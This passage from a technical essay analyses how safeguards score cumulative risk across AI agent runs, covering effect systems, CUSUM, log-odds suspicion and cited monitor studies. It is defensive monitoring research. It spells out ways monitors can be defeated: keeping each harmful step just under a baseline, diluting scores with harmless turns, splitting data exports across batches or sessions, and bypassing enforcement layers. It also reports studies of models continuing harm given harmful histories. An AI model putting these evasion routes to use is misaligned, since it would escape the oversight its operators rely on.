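If the only difficulty is telling high scores apart, a logarithm works better than an average. −log(1 − R), where R is now the unweighted score, increases with every risky action and has no upper limit. For small risks, it almost equals the sum of the individual actions' risks. Scores of 0.999 and 0.99999 become 6.9 and 11.5, which are easier to compare. The logarithm doesn't correct for dependence or for inflated scores on harmless actions.

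### Forecasting harms too rare to appear in tests

A small test may miss low-probability risks that can matter at scale. Suppose one request in 100,000 has a 50% chance of producing a dangerous answer and the rest have none. A random test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including such a request.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such risks before deployment. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour. This probability can be small but nonzero even if the model refuses every time the tester tries the query. For n queries with one answer each, they calculate the aggregate risk as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i.

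Independence is easier to defend for these queries than for the actions in an agent's run, because each query is answered separately and one answer doesn't affect the next. However, the test may not include the queries with the highest probabilities.

The forecast uses the pattern among the highest probabilities that the test did find. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score ψ = −log(−log p). For high scores, they expect a nearly straight line:

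log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Even if the test had only 1,000 queries, extending the line gives, for example, the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed. To forecast the aggregate risk, they draw many probabilities at random, using the test results for ordinary queries and the extended line for rare ones.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 or 1,000 test queries to forecast the aggregate risk for 10,000 to 500,000 queries. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was typically off by a factor of about 300. The aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high probability.

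An error of a factor of 20 is too large for setting a precise limit, since a true risk of 0.1% could be forecast as 2% or 0.005%. But the forecast can still indicate that a behaviour absent from testing may appear in deployment. Forecasts of the single most dangerous query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

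The forecasts depend heavily on the test set because they use only its ten highest scores. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, so they didn't count other wordings of the same information. Jones and colleagues studied deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test and assumed that both would involve the same kinds of queries. An attacker who changes tactics after each refusal would violate that assumption.

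A developer could use the method on an agent by saving the state before an action and sampling the agent's next action many times. This might reveal small risks that would not show up in a single run, and it would improve the estimate for each action. The developer would still have to measure how harms cluster within runs before multiplying the estimates.

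## When order and combination create the harm

An agent that reads a private file and then sends a message outside the company may leak the file. If it sends the message first, the message can't contain anything from the file. Both runs contain the same two actions, so a safeguard that scores each action in isolation gives both runs the same scores.

Suppose the read and the send each score 0.01. In either order, the list of scores is (0.01, 0.01), so the maximum rule gives 0.01, the additive rule 0.02 and the probabilistic rule 0.0199. No rule that uses only these scores can distinguish the two runs, because the scores are the same for both.

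Giving the read and the send different scores wouldn't reliably expose the leak. If the read scored 0.01 and the send 0.02, a rule that weighted later actions more heavily could give the two orders different results. But it would treat reading a public web page, also scored at 0.01, exactly like reading the private file. To detect the leak, a rule needs both the kind of action behind each score and the order of the actions. Metere's sets of capabilities leave out the order, so they would be the same for both runs.

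### Effects that depend on order

Some effect systems do keep track of order. Gordon (2018), in *Polymorphic Iterable Sequential Effect Systems*, gives them a common mathematical structure called an effect quantale. It has a set of effects and two operations:

- a ⊔ b, the join, is the effect of code that does either a or b.
- a ▷ b is the effect of code that does a and then b.

A neutral effect I changes nothing, so I ▷ a = a ▷ I = a. Grouping doesn't matter in a longer sequence, so (a ▷ b) ▷ c = a ▷ (b ▷ c). The two operations also have to satisfy

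a ▷ (b ⊔ c) = (a ▷ b) ⊔ (a ▷ c),

and the same law with a on the right. Without these laws, a programmer who moved a shared step out of two branches could change the program's label without changing its behaviour.

Nothing requires a ▷ b to equal b ▷ a. Gordon gives the example of locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. Code that acquires a lock and then releases it can work without interference, but code that releases the lock and then reacquires it leaves a gap in which another part of the program can change the data.

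If ▷ is the same operation as ⊔, the structure is an ordinary effect system, and on a ranked scale it is the maximum rule. The additive rule also fits the structure, with addition for sequences and the maximum for alternatives. Gordon knew of no published effect system whose sequencing operation ignored order but differed from the join, although Barthe and colleagues' failure bounds combine this way. The probabilistic rule also satisfies the laws. All three rules miss the leak because they give a ▷ b and b ▷ a the same value.

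An effect quantale can also leave a sequence undefined. *Effect Systems as Abstract Interpretations* (Gordon, 2026) gives the example of a lock that a program must not acquire twice in a row. The system assigns no effect to the double acquisition, so the compiler rejects the program. A safeguard for agents could likewise block a forbidden sequence instead of giving it a high score. If sending after reading internal documents is undefined, the quantale's laws make sending after reading passwords undefined too, provided passwords rank above internal documents.

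### A table for reading and sending

Suppose a neutral action has no risk, and a private read and an outside send are each low-risk. A safeguard could combine them as follows:

| First action | Then neutral | Then private read | Then outside send |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | Neutral (none) | Read (low) | Send (low) |
| **Private read** | Read (low) | Read (low) | **Leak (high)** |
| **Outside send** | Send (low) | Send, then read (low) | Send (low) |

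Reading and then sending gets a higher grade than either action alone, while sending and then reading still gets a low grade. The maximum rule would grade both orders low.

Sending and then reading needs its own label. If the safeguard kept only the grade "low", it would lose the fact that the agent has read private data and miss the leak when the agent sent a second message. The safeguard should combine the labels and convert the result to a grade only when it needs one.

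The five labels form an effect quantale if a leak ranks highest, "send, then read" comes next, and a read or a send alone ranks above neutral. A team can then combine the labels of separate runs. If one agent reads a private file and hands its work to another agent that sends a message, the two labels combine into a leak, although neither agent's log contains one.

The table also has an obvious weakness because it treats every message after a private read as a leak, even if the agent only emails a supplier about a delivery date.

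In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor that looks for dangerous combinations. It records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and how reversible its latest action is. Twelve hand-written rules then assign each of the 60 possible states one of five risk levels. For example, accessing credentials is "elevated" on its own but a violation when combined with an irreversible network request.

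The data and tool levels are running maxima, so the monitor handles combinations better than order. For example, an agent could email a harmless note, read a password and then permanently delete a local file. The monitor would assign it the same state as an agent that had emailed the password.

Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks. They used most of these runs to estimate how often an agent moves from one risk level to another, so that a monitor could warn when a violation was likely within a few steps. On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step without seeing the earlier ones caught 20 violations and wrongly flagged 13 safe runs.

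The type of task explains most of this result, so it is weaker evidence for tracking combinations than it seems. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs contained a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 technical runs. Flagging every communication and data-handling run at the start would catch 97% of the violations and wrongly flag 12% of the safe runs, which is about as good as the monitor. The labels also come mainly from tool names and file sensitivity. Nobody checked whether each email contained private data, so the results don't measure real leaks.

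*Proactive Runtime Enforcement of LLM Agent Safety via Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a similar method, which learns from past runs how agents move between states and intervenes when the estimated chance of reaching an unsafe state passes a limit the user sets. With low limits, the method intervened early in up to 93.6% of unsafe household tasks.

### Checking order in an agent's program

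Order also matters when one step should always come before another, such as asking for approval before changing a code repository. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent programming language that can enforce such requirements. The developer writes the agent's tools and workflow in ETAS and adds a rule about the order in which the agent asks the outside system to perform operations.

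Before the run, the compiler works out which sequences of requests the program could make. If they all obey the rule, the program passes. If they all break it, the compiler rejects the program. If only some break it, the compiler accepts the program but keeps a monitor, which checks each request during the run and halts the program before the first one that would break the rule. For the approval rule, the monitor only has to record whether the agent has asked for approval.

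ETAS records a request even when nothing outside the program changes. Developers often test an agent with a dry run, in which a stand-in accepts each write without changing any files. Standard languages of this type would drop those writes from the program's label, but ETAS keeps them, so an unapproved write fails the check in a dry run too.

Tan and colleagues prove that no run can make a sequence of requests that breaks its rule, whether the compiler or the monitor does the checking. The proof assumes that every outside action passes through ETAS, so an agent that found another way to reach the network would escape the check.

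The guarantee also covers only what the rule states. The approval rule requires the agent to ask for approval, but not to receive it, and a single request satisfies the rule for any number of later writes. Separate checks must verify that approval was given and that it covers each write.

A ban on sending after a private read is harder to write in ETAS than the approval rule. The formal core of ETAS can express this ban, along with any other pattern a finite-state machine can check. But the ordering clause that developers write only requires one operation to occur before the first use of another. It can't distinguish "send, read" from "send, read, send", because the first send precedes the first read in both. A developer could instead require approval before any outside message, which would be safer but would interrupt more harmless work.

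The safety tests were small. Tan and colleagues wrote a coding agent in ETAS and tested one of its components in ten scenarios with scripted model replies. Four scenarios finished and six stopped where they should have. They also gave the compiler six short programs. It accepted the two valid ones and rejected the four with deliberate faults, such as a write placed before the approval request. The tests show that the checks work as designed, but not how often they would stop a live model from causing harm.

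The larger experiments measured efficiency and task performance. Compiler optimisations cut execution time by 23.2% and the amount of text sent to the model by 67.8%. In another test, repeatedly revising an agent's code, with the compiler rechecking each version, raised the agent's accuracy on financial questions from 69.9% to 78.9%.

Developers can also check the order of actions without rewriting the agent. Shen and colleagues built STAR-Guard for agents that lose track of a safety constraint over a long conversation. It stores each constraint, reminds the agent of it when the task resumes, and compares every proposed action with a record of earlier confirmations. If a required step is missing, STAR-Guard either carries out that step first or blocks the action. It cut GPT-5.5's rate of unsafe completions from 12.4% to zero on 103 test cases, each repeated five times. However, STAR-Guard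 relies on a language model to extract the constraints from the conversation, so it can't enforce any that the model misses.

### Earlier actions that raise later risk

The read-and-send table gives each action a fixed effect, but an agent's behaviour can change during a run. The 2025 workshop paper *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents* describes a feedback loop in which an agent's actions put its environment into a risky state, which makes further risky actions more likely. The paper expresses this as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action changes the state and the state affects what happens next. The feedback occurred in the paper's experiment, which was based on traffic monitoring.

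To see how such feedback affects a run's risk, suppose each action has a 1% chance of causing harm until the first harm occurs, and a 10% chance after that.

| Over 100 actions | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one harm | 63% | 63% |
| Expected number of harms | 1.0 | 4.3 |

The chance of at least one harm is the same because the feedback starts only after the first harm. If a harmless action could also trigger the risky state, that chance would rise too. A scorer that gave every action a 1% risk would underestimate the expected number of harms by a factor of four.

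In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) directly tested whether harmful earlier actions lead to further harmful ones. The study gave 17 models 100 short scenarios, each with a history of three harmful actions. The model then chose whether to repair the harm, ask for oversight, continue, or make things worse. In one scenario, someone had bought a leaked exam paper and used it to study.

With a neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose a harmful option. When the prompt also told them to stay consistent with the earlier strategy, they chose one in 91% to 98% of scenarios. The instruction had little effect when the earlier actions were all safe, with no model choosing a harmful option more than 8% of the time.

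The number of harmful actions needed to change behaviour varied widely between models. Under the consistency prompt, one harmful action raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 4% to 100%. GPT-5.5 stayed at or below 3% after one and reached 76% after two. A team therefore can't measure the feedback in one model and assume it applies to another.

These were multiple-choice questions about invented histories, with the models' reasoning switched off, so the percentages may not apply to agents doing real tasks. The neutral prompt is also closer to ordinary use than an instruction to stay consistent, but some models often continued the harm without that instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose a harmful option in 76% of scenarios under the neutral prompt, though this fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado changed the order of the options.

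Good behaviour can also raise later risk. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports that after an agent handles one item correctly, it becomes more likely to break the rules on a similar item later in the session. A safeguard that lowers its risk estimate after every correct action could therefore lower it when the risk has risen.

### Undoing harm

Agents can also undo their own actions, for example by restoring a deleted table from a backup. None of the three rules can represent this, because without negative scores, their results never fall as a run gets longer.

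An order-sensitive rule can let a later action cancel an earlier one. In Gordon's system for locks, acquiring a lock and then releasing it combine into the neutral effect. Similarly, an agent might give an outside account access to a folder and then remove that access. A safeguard can track how much access remains open, and the count returns to zero once the agent has removed all the access it granted.

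But closing access doesn't undo any copying that happened while the folder was open. If an outsider has a 0.1% chance of copying the folder each minute, ten minutes of access create a risk of about 1%, which still counts toward the run's total after the agent removes access. The safeguard needs one number for current exposure, which can fall, and another for the harm that may already have occurred.

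*MobileGrail* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, separates preparation from harm by finding the action that first produces a violation. In its bank transfer example, the agent selects the wrong recipient, enters an amount and taps "Confirm". Only the tap is unsafe, because the agent could still have gone back before it. The transfer is still a violation even if the money can be recovered.

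Shen and colleagues also count a run as unsafe if either its actions or its final state broke the constraint, even if the damage was later repaired. This is sensible for reporting how often an agent breaks its rules, but less useful for estimating loss, since a refunded transfer costs much less than a permanent one. A team may need to record both the violation and the loss that remained after the repair.

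Treating violations as permanent can also make a conclusion sound worse than it is. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. In their model, an agent can reach the "violated" level from every other level and can never leave it, so a violation is certain over an unlimited number of steps. But in the same model, the chance of a violation within five steps is less than 5% for technical tasks.

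If repairs had negative scores, an agent could use one good action to cancel an unrelated harm. Rodríguez Salgado scores harmful actions above zero and harm-avoiding ones below it. In the exam scenario, the three earlier actions score 5, 6 and 7, and telling the instructor scores −10. The study uses these numbers only to grade single choices. If a safeguard added them over a run, two such reports would bring the total to −2, and the total would no longer show the cheating. A repair should lower only the score of the harm it repairs, and never below zero.

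### The cost of specifying combinations

Somebody has to list the dangerous combinations in advance. With ten kinds of action, there are 100 ordered pairs and 1,000 ordered sequences of three. Most are harmless, but the safeguard will miss any dangerous one left off the list. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept their list to twelve rules by grouping actions into a few broad levels, but as a result their monitor treated a summary with the personal details removed the same as a copy of the original records.

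The alternative is to track where data goes. A safeguard can mark everything that comes from a private file and keep the mark when the agent copies or transforms the data. A message then counts as a leak only if it contains marked data. This would clear the email about the delivery date and catch the certificate leak in the *G-CARB* example.

Language models make this kind of tracking difficult. Once a model has read a private file, anything it writes could be based on that file. A strict tracker has to mark all of it, which brings back the table's false alarms. A looser tracker that searches messages for matching text would miss a paraphrase. Odersky and colleagues' container for confidential data avoids the problem by never showing the contents to the model, but that works only for tasks the agent can do without reading the data.

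## Accumulating suspicion across a run

Suppose two agents each delete the wrong table from a customer database. One misread its instructions, and the other obeyed an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page. The harm so far is the same, but the hijacked agent is more likely to do further damage. A safeguard therefore needs separate estimates of how much harm a run has caused and how likely it is that the agent or its user is working toward a harmful goal.

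The estimated harm total can keep growing during a run. Suspicion is a belief about a hidden fact, so it can't go beyond certainty, and it should fall when the agent behaves as an honest one would.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), a paper on detecting misuse spread over several sessions, argues for tracking a user's intent separately from the harmful capability the user has built up. Users can easily reword a request to look innocent, but they have a harder time disguising what the system has produced for them. A single combined score would also prevent an organisation from setting a different tolerance for each.

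The two estimates are still linked, because the next action's risk of harm rises with the chance that the run is compromised.

### Adding evidence as log-odds

Suppose there is one bad run for every 1,000 good ones, so the odds that a run is bad start at 1 to 1,000. A monitor then detects five weak signals, such as a search for passwords that the task doesn't require. Each signal is three times as likely in a bad run as in a good one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this factor of three, called the likelihood ratio, for each signal.

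| Signals seen | Odds that the run is bad | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3 to 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 9 to 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 27 to 1,000 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 81 to 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 243 to 1,000 | 19.5% |

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(new odds) = log(starting odds) + the sum of the log likelihood ratios.

Here that gives −6.91 + 5 × 1.10 = −1.41, which is the logarithm of 0.243.

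The probabilistic rule would give the wrong answer because it treats five pieces of evidence about the same fact as five separate chances of something going wrong. Any one of these signals alone implies a 0.3% chance that the run is bad, and combining five such chances with the rule gives only 1.5%.

The starting odds matter as much as the signals. If only one run in 100,000 were bad, the same five signals would leave the probability at about 0.24%.

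Actions without a signal are evidence too. Suppose the signal appears in 3% of actions in bad runs and 1% in good runs. An action without it has a likelihood ratio of 97/99, or about 0.98. If the five signals came from a run of 100 actions, the other 95 would lower the odds from 243:1,000 to about 35:1,000. In a run of 400 actions, the odds would fall to about 1:13,000, below the starting odds. A good run of that length would contain four signals on average and a bad run twelve, so five signals are evidence of a good run. A monitor that counts only the signals will eventually flag almost every long run.

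To calculate a likelihood ratio, the developer has to specify what bad behaviour looks like. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares how likely an action is under a suspected deviation with how likely it is under the expected policy. The exact deviation is rarely known in advance, so the paper suggests averaging the ratio over a range of plausible deviations.

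If the ratios are correct, this method also controls false alarms, because their product reaches 20 at some point in at most 5% of good runs, however long the runs are. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) uses this property, known as Ville's inequality, to look for agents that secretly cooperate. However, confirming collusion this way usually takes longer than with a test whose length is fixed in advance.

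### Signals with a common cause

Multiplying by three each time assumes that every signal provides new information. Suppose a project keeps ordinary settings in a file called "passwords", and the monitor flags the agent whenever it opens the file. Once the agent has opened it, an honest agent and a hijacked one may be equally likely to open it again. If so, the next four signals each have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the correct odds after all five are 3 to 1,000, and the monitor's figure of 243 to 1,000 is 81 times too high.

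If each repeat did provide some information, with a ratio of 1.5, the odds would be about 15 to 1,000. Even this partial dependence lowers the probability from 19.5% to 1.5%.

The monitor's own mistakes can also be linked. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on agent memory, notes that language models make correlated errors. If the monitor repeated an error, each repeat would look like new evidence.

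The remedy is to estimate how much more likely each signal is in a bad run than in a good one, given the signals already seen. Multiplying these ratios gives the right odds even when the signals depend on each other, but estimating them takes many labelled runs. A simpler approach is to count each type of signal only once. This prevents the error with the settings file, but it also discards the evidence from an agent's repeated attempts to get passwords.

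### Detecting a change partway through

The calculation so far assumes that a run is either good or bad from start to finish. But an agent may work honestly for 300 actions and then read an attacker's instructions. With the figures above, 300 actions without a signal would lower the log-odds by about 6, and it would take about six signals to cancel that out.

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, avoids this delay. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for monitoring the quality of manufactured goods. For an agent, it works as follows:

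1. Choose a baseline slightly above the average score of normal actions.
2. After each action, subtract the baseline from its score and add the difference to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

As a formula, Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), where xₜ is the score of action t and k is the baseline. With a baseline of 2 and a threshold of 5, a short run might look like this:

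| Action | Score | Score minus baseline | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | +2 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | +1 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | +2 | **5 (alarm)** |

No action scores above 4, so a limit of 5 on single actions would never stop this run. Without the reset to zero, the total after action 8 would be only 3, because the low scores at the start would offset the higher ones later.

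*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) equivalently defines the CUSUM total as the largest sum over all possible starting points. CUSUM therefore checks every point at which the agent might have turned bad. In the table, the largest sum starts at action 6. If the scores are log likelihood ratios, the baseline can be zero, because they already average below zero in good runs.

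CUSUM detects a change faster when the new scores exceed the baseline by more. An average excess of 1 per action reaches a threshold of 5 in about five actions, while an average excess of 0.1 could take about fifty. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) proves a related result for monitoring employees. If malicious behaviour adds evidence at a reliably positive average rate, the expected time to reach the threshold is finite.

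That guarantee does not hold if bad actions score below the baseline on average. *Many Steps into One* cites earlier work that found detection can then take longer than the typical wait for a false alarm. In the example above, an agent whose harmful actions all scored 1.9 would keep the total at zero indefinitely.

CUSUM also raises more false alarms in longer runs. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a statistics textbook, uses a threshold of 5 standard deviations and a baseline half a standard deviation above normal. With these settings, a chart that detects both rises and falls averages 465 observations between false alarms. A monitor that detects only rises would average about twice that, but it would still raise an alarm in nearly one in five good runs of 200 actions.

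CUSUM doesn't require examples of bad runs. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies it to how surprising each step is, using a baseline fitted only to healthy runs. But an honest agent on an unfamiliar task can also take surprising steps, so surprise is weaker evidence of bad intent than a likelihood ratio.

### CUSUM in SafeDream

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM to detect multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user gradually leads a language model into producing content it would normally refuse. Before each reply, SafeDream calculates a risk score r between 0 and 1 from the model's internal activations. It converts this score to log-odds, log(r/(1 − r)), subtracts the average log-odds for benign conversations, and adds the result to the CUSUM total.

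Suppose benign turns have average log-odds of −3, a risk score of about 5%. A turn with a risk score of 10% has log-odds of −2.2, so it adds 0.8 to the total. Several such turns can trigger an alarm even though none of them looks dangerous.

When the total is close to the threshold, SafeDream also simulates eight ways the conversation could continue as an attack and eight ways it could continue harmlessly. It raises an early alarm if the simulated attacks push the total much higher than the harmless continuations do.

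On three benchmarks, SafeDream raised the alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied, with false alarms in 6.6% to 8.0% of benign conversations. Yan and colleagues also removed parts of the system and repeated the test on their main benchmark:

| Version | Attacks detected | Average warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 1.11 turns | 7.9% |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 1.49 turns | 13.8% |
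| Without simulation | 75.4% | 0.53 turns | 10.2% |

CUSUM reduced false alarms, but the system also detected fewer attacks and gave less warning. A stricter threshold on single turns might have had a similar effect. Showing that CUSUM is better would still require comparing the system with and without it at the same false-alarm rate.

The baseline could also cause problems in long agent runs. Yan and colleagues set it at the benign average rather than above it, so nothing pulls the total down during normal work, and random variation gradually pushes it up. If the scores vary independently, the total will average about 1.3 standard deviations after five benign turns but about 11 after 200. Conversations in the main benchmark averaged about five turns, so it would not have revealed this problem.

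### Why averages can't build up

Many monitors smooth their scores with an average instead. No average can exceed the highest score that goes into it. Let M be the highest of the scores s₁, s₂, … sₙ, and let the weights w₁, w₂, … wₙ be zero or more and add up to 1. Then

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≤ w₁M + w₂M + … + wₙM = M.

The same is true if recent actions get more weight. If every action scores just below the limit, the average never reaches it, however long the run.

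Before each action an agent takes, the safeguard in *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the immediate hazard of the action and the risk that the run as a whole is heading towards harm. It smooths the estimate for the run in two ways. One is an exponential moving average, eₜ = βeₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)pₜ, where pₜ is the latest estimate and β sets how slowly older ones fade. The other is the plain average of the last few estimates.

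For the eight scores in the CUSUM table, a moving average with β = 0.5 ends at 3.4, and the average of the last three scores is 3.7. If every later action scored 3, both averages would settle at 3, while the CUSUM total would rise by 1 with each action. Averages therefore help detect that recent behaviour has become riskier, but they don't show how long the change has lasted.

DreamGuard combines the two averages with the immediate hazard using a weighted form of the probabilistic rule. If all three were 0.3 and had full weight, the result would be 0.66. But both averages come from the same estimates, so combining them partly counts the same evidence twice. The combined score is not a probability of harm, but it can still be useful for ranking. Lin and colleagues set its threshold using safe runs.

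On test runs from Dhodapkar and Pishori's dataset, DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. The test was probably small, since these percentages match 26 of 27 and 1 of 27. The type of task alone also predicts most violations in that dataset. On a different security benchmark, removing the averages cut the share of unsafe runs flagged from 77.2% to 70.1% and raised false alarms from 9.8% to 10.9%. It barely changed how often DreamGuard stepped in before the first hazardous action (34.8% with the averages, 34.2% without).

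A discounted sum is a compromise between an average and a full total. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) scores how far each step departs from the task that the user authorised, and updates a total with sₜ = γsₜ₋₁ + uₜ, where uₜ is the new score and γ is a number below 1. If every step has the same score u, the total approaches u/(1 − γ), which is ten times u when γ is 0.9. Repeated small departures can therefore trigger an alarm, unless they are so small that this limit is below the alarm threshold. The method also keeps a moving average to help distinguish lasting drift from a brief spike.

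Evaluations of agent monitors often use a run's highest step score to decide whether to flag the run, so longer runs can produce more false alarms even when the monitor smooths its scores.

### Combining the peak with persistence

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proposes a formula for firewalls that have to judge a conversation without calling a language model. The firewall searches each message for suspicious phrases in several categories and scores the message from 0 to 1. Corll first considered a weighted average of these scores, with a blocking threshold of 0.7. But if each turn of a four-turn attack scores 0.5, the average is also 0.5, and the firewall lets the conversation through.

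The proposed formula is

score = peak + 0.45 × (matching turns / all turns) + 0.15 × (categories matched − 1) + bonuses,

with the result capped at 1. The peak is the highest score of any turn. The bonuses are 0.2 if scores keep rising over at least three turns and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The four-turn attack now scores 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, so the firewall blocks it. A conversation with one 0.3 match in four turns scores 0.41 and passes.

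Corll tested the formula on 10,654 conversations. It detected 534 of 588 attacks, or 90.8%, and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 benign conversations, or 1.2%. A flag is about 76 times as likely for an attack as for a benign conversation. But if one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, only about 7% of flagged conversations would be attacks.

The detection rate probably wouldn't be as high for real attacks. Corll wrote nine of the attacks by hand and assembled the other 579 from sentences in a collection of single-message attacks, choosing sentences that fitted the firewall's categories. The formula detected none of the attacks in two other datasets, where the attackers used innocuous wording. Corll treats those attacks as out of scope because a phrase search can't recognise them.

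The result also depends heavily on the 0.45 multiplier. Raising it from 0.375 to 0.400 increased the detection rate from 77.4% to 89.8%, because attacks that scored 0.3 on every turn then reached exactly 0.7. Corll says the final test used conversations set aside from tuning, but reports the same numbers of attacks and benign conversations for the tuning and the final test, so the multiplier may have been fitted to the test data.

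The score rises with the share of suspicious turns but not with their number. An attack with 20 suspicious turns out of 20 gets the same score as one with four out of four, although it provides far more evidence. Harmless turns can also lower the share. Four turns that each score 0.3 in the same category give a total of 0.75, which the firewall blocks. Adding one harmless turn cuts the share to four-fifths and the total to 0.66, so the conversation passes. With CUSUM, a harmless turn before the attack would make no difference if the total was already zero, but one in the middle of the attack would lower the total.

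## Checking whether a rule can be defeated by splitting

An agent may export 10,000 customer records in one action or in a hundred, and it may have no choice if the database returns only 100 records at a time. The harm is the same either way, so the run should get the same score. A developer can test this by replacing one action with k smaller ones that have the same total effect, then checking whether the run's score falls. If it does, the score depends on how the agent divides its work, and anyone can lower it by dividing the work further.

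### The arithmetic of splitting

Suppose one action scores 0.5, and the smaller actions that replace it share that score equally.

| Rule | One action of 0.5 | Ten of 0.05 | A hundred of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Discounted sum (γ = 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Probabilistic | 0.5 | 0.401 | 0.394 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The maximum and the mean both fall in proportion to the number of pieces. Adding nine harmless actions to the original one would also cut the mean to 0.05. The discounted sum stays fairly close to the original risk with ten pieces but not with a hundred, because the early pieces count for little by the time the later ones are added.

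The probabilistic score is 1 − (1 − 0.5/k)ᵏ, which approaches 1 − e^(−0.5), or 0.393, as k grows, so splitting into more than ten pieces lowers it very little further. For an action that scores s, the limit is 1 − e^(−s), so a score of 0.02 can fall only to 0.0198. An action that is certain to cause harm has the largest possible drop, from 1 to 0.632.

This drop can be correct. If each of the ten pieces has an independent 5% chance of causing a leak, the expected number of leaks is still 0.5. But some runs now have two or more leaks, so the chance of at least one leak has fallen to 40%. If splitting instead left that chance at 50%, each piece would need a 6.7% chance of causing a leak. The probabilistic rule would then give 0.5, while the sum would rise to 0.67. Each rule passes the test for the quantity it measures.

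The maximum rule fails in both cases, but the failure matters only if the action can be split. Restarting a hospital's main server, for example, takes a single command that can't be split into smaller ones.

### What the scorer has to do

The table assumes that the pieces' scores add up to the original score, but whether they do depends on the scorer. If the scorer gives every piece zero, all five rules give zero. A floor can have the same effect. If a safeguard ignores scores below 0.01, a score of 0.5 split equally still sums to 0.5 across ten pieces, but to zero across a hundred.

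The additive rule resists splitting only if, for every way of dividing an action,

score(whole) ≤ score(piece 1) + score(piece 2) + … + score(piece k).

Even accurate scores can break this condition. In Brian and colleagues' fish experiment, the mixture had a much larger effect than the sum of its ingredients' separate effects. A scorer that rates an export of 10,000 records as alarming and an export of 100 as routine has the same weakness.

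A scorer that remembers earlier actions can avoid it. Let h(x) be the harm from exporting x records in total. If the scorer charges each action only for the increase in h, the scores for batches of x₁, x₂, … records add up to

[h(x₁) − h(0)] + [h(x₁ + x₂) − h(x₁)] + … = h(total) − h(0).

The terms in between cancel, so splitting into batches doesn't change the total, whatever the shape of h. Suppose the first 1,000 records do no harm and each further record costs $5. A single export of 10,000 records scores $45,000. If the same records are exported in a hundred batches of 100, the first ten batches score nothing and the other ninety score $500 each, which also comes to $45,000. A scorer that rated each batch in isolation would score every batch zero.

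This works only if one total covers all the batches. If the count restarts with each session, ten sessions of 1,000 records each get a risk score of zero. What the total covers therefore matters as much as the rule and the scorer.

A developer should run the splitting test on the whole safeguard, not just on the formula. The developer could take actions that its team agrees are harmful, write equivalent versions in two, ten and a hundred parts, and score every version from start to finish. If splitting lowers the final score, the fault is in the rule when the parts' scores still add up to the original action's score, and in the scorer when they add up to less.

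### Information leaked about a secret

Information theory provides a measure that accounts for every piece of a leak. It measures information in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or 13.3 bits. If C is the secret and Y₁, Y₂, … Yₙ are an agent's outputs, the information they reveal about C follows a chain rule:

I(Y₁, …, Yₙ; C) = I(Y₁; C) + I(Y₂; C | Y₁) + … + I(Yₙ; C | Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁).

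The vertical bar means "given", so each term counts only the information that an output adds to the earlier ones. Revealing the PIN all at once leaks 13.3 bits, and revealing it one digit at a time leaks 3.3 bits four times, which is the same total. Revealing the same digit again leaks nothing more. Revealing that the last digit is even leaks 1 bit, and then revealing the digit itself leaks the remaining 2.3 bits.

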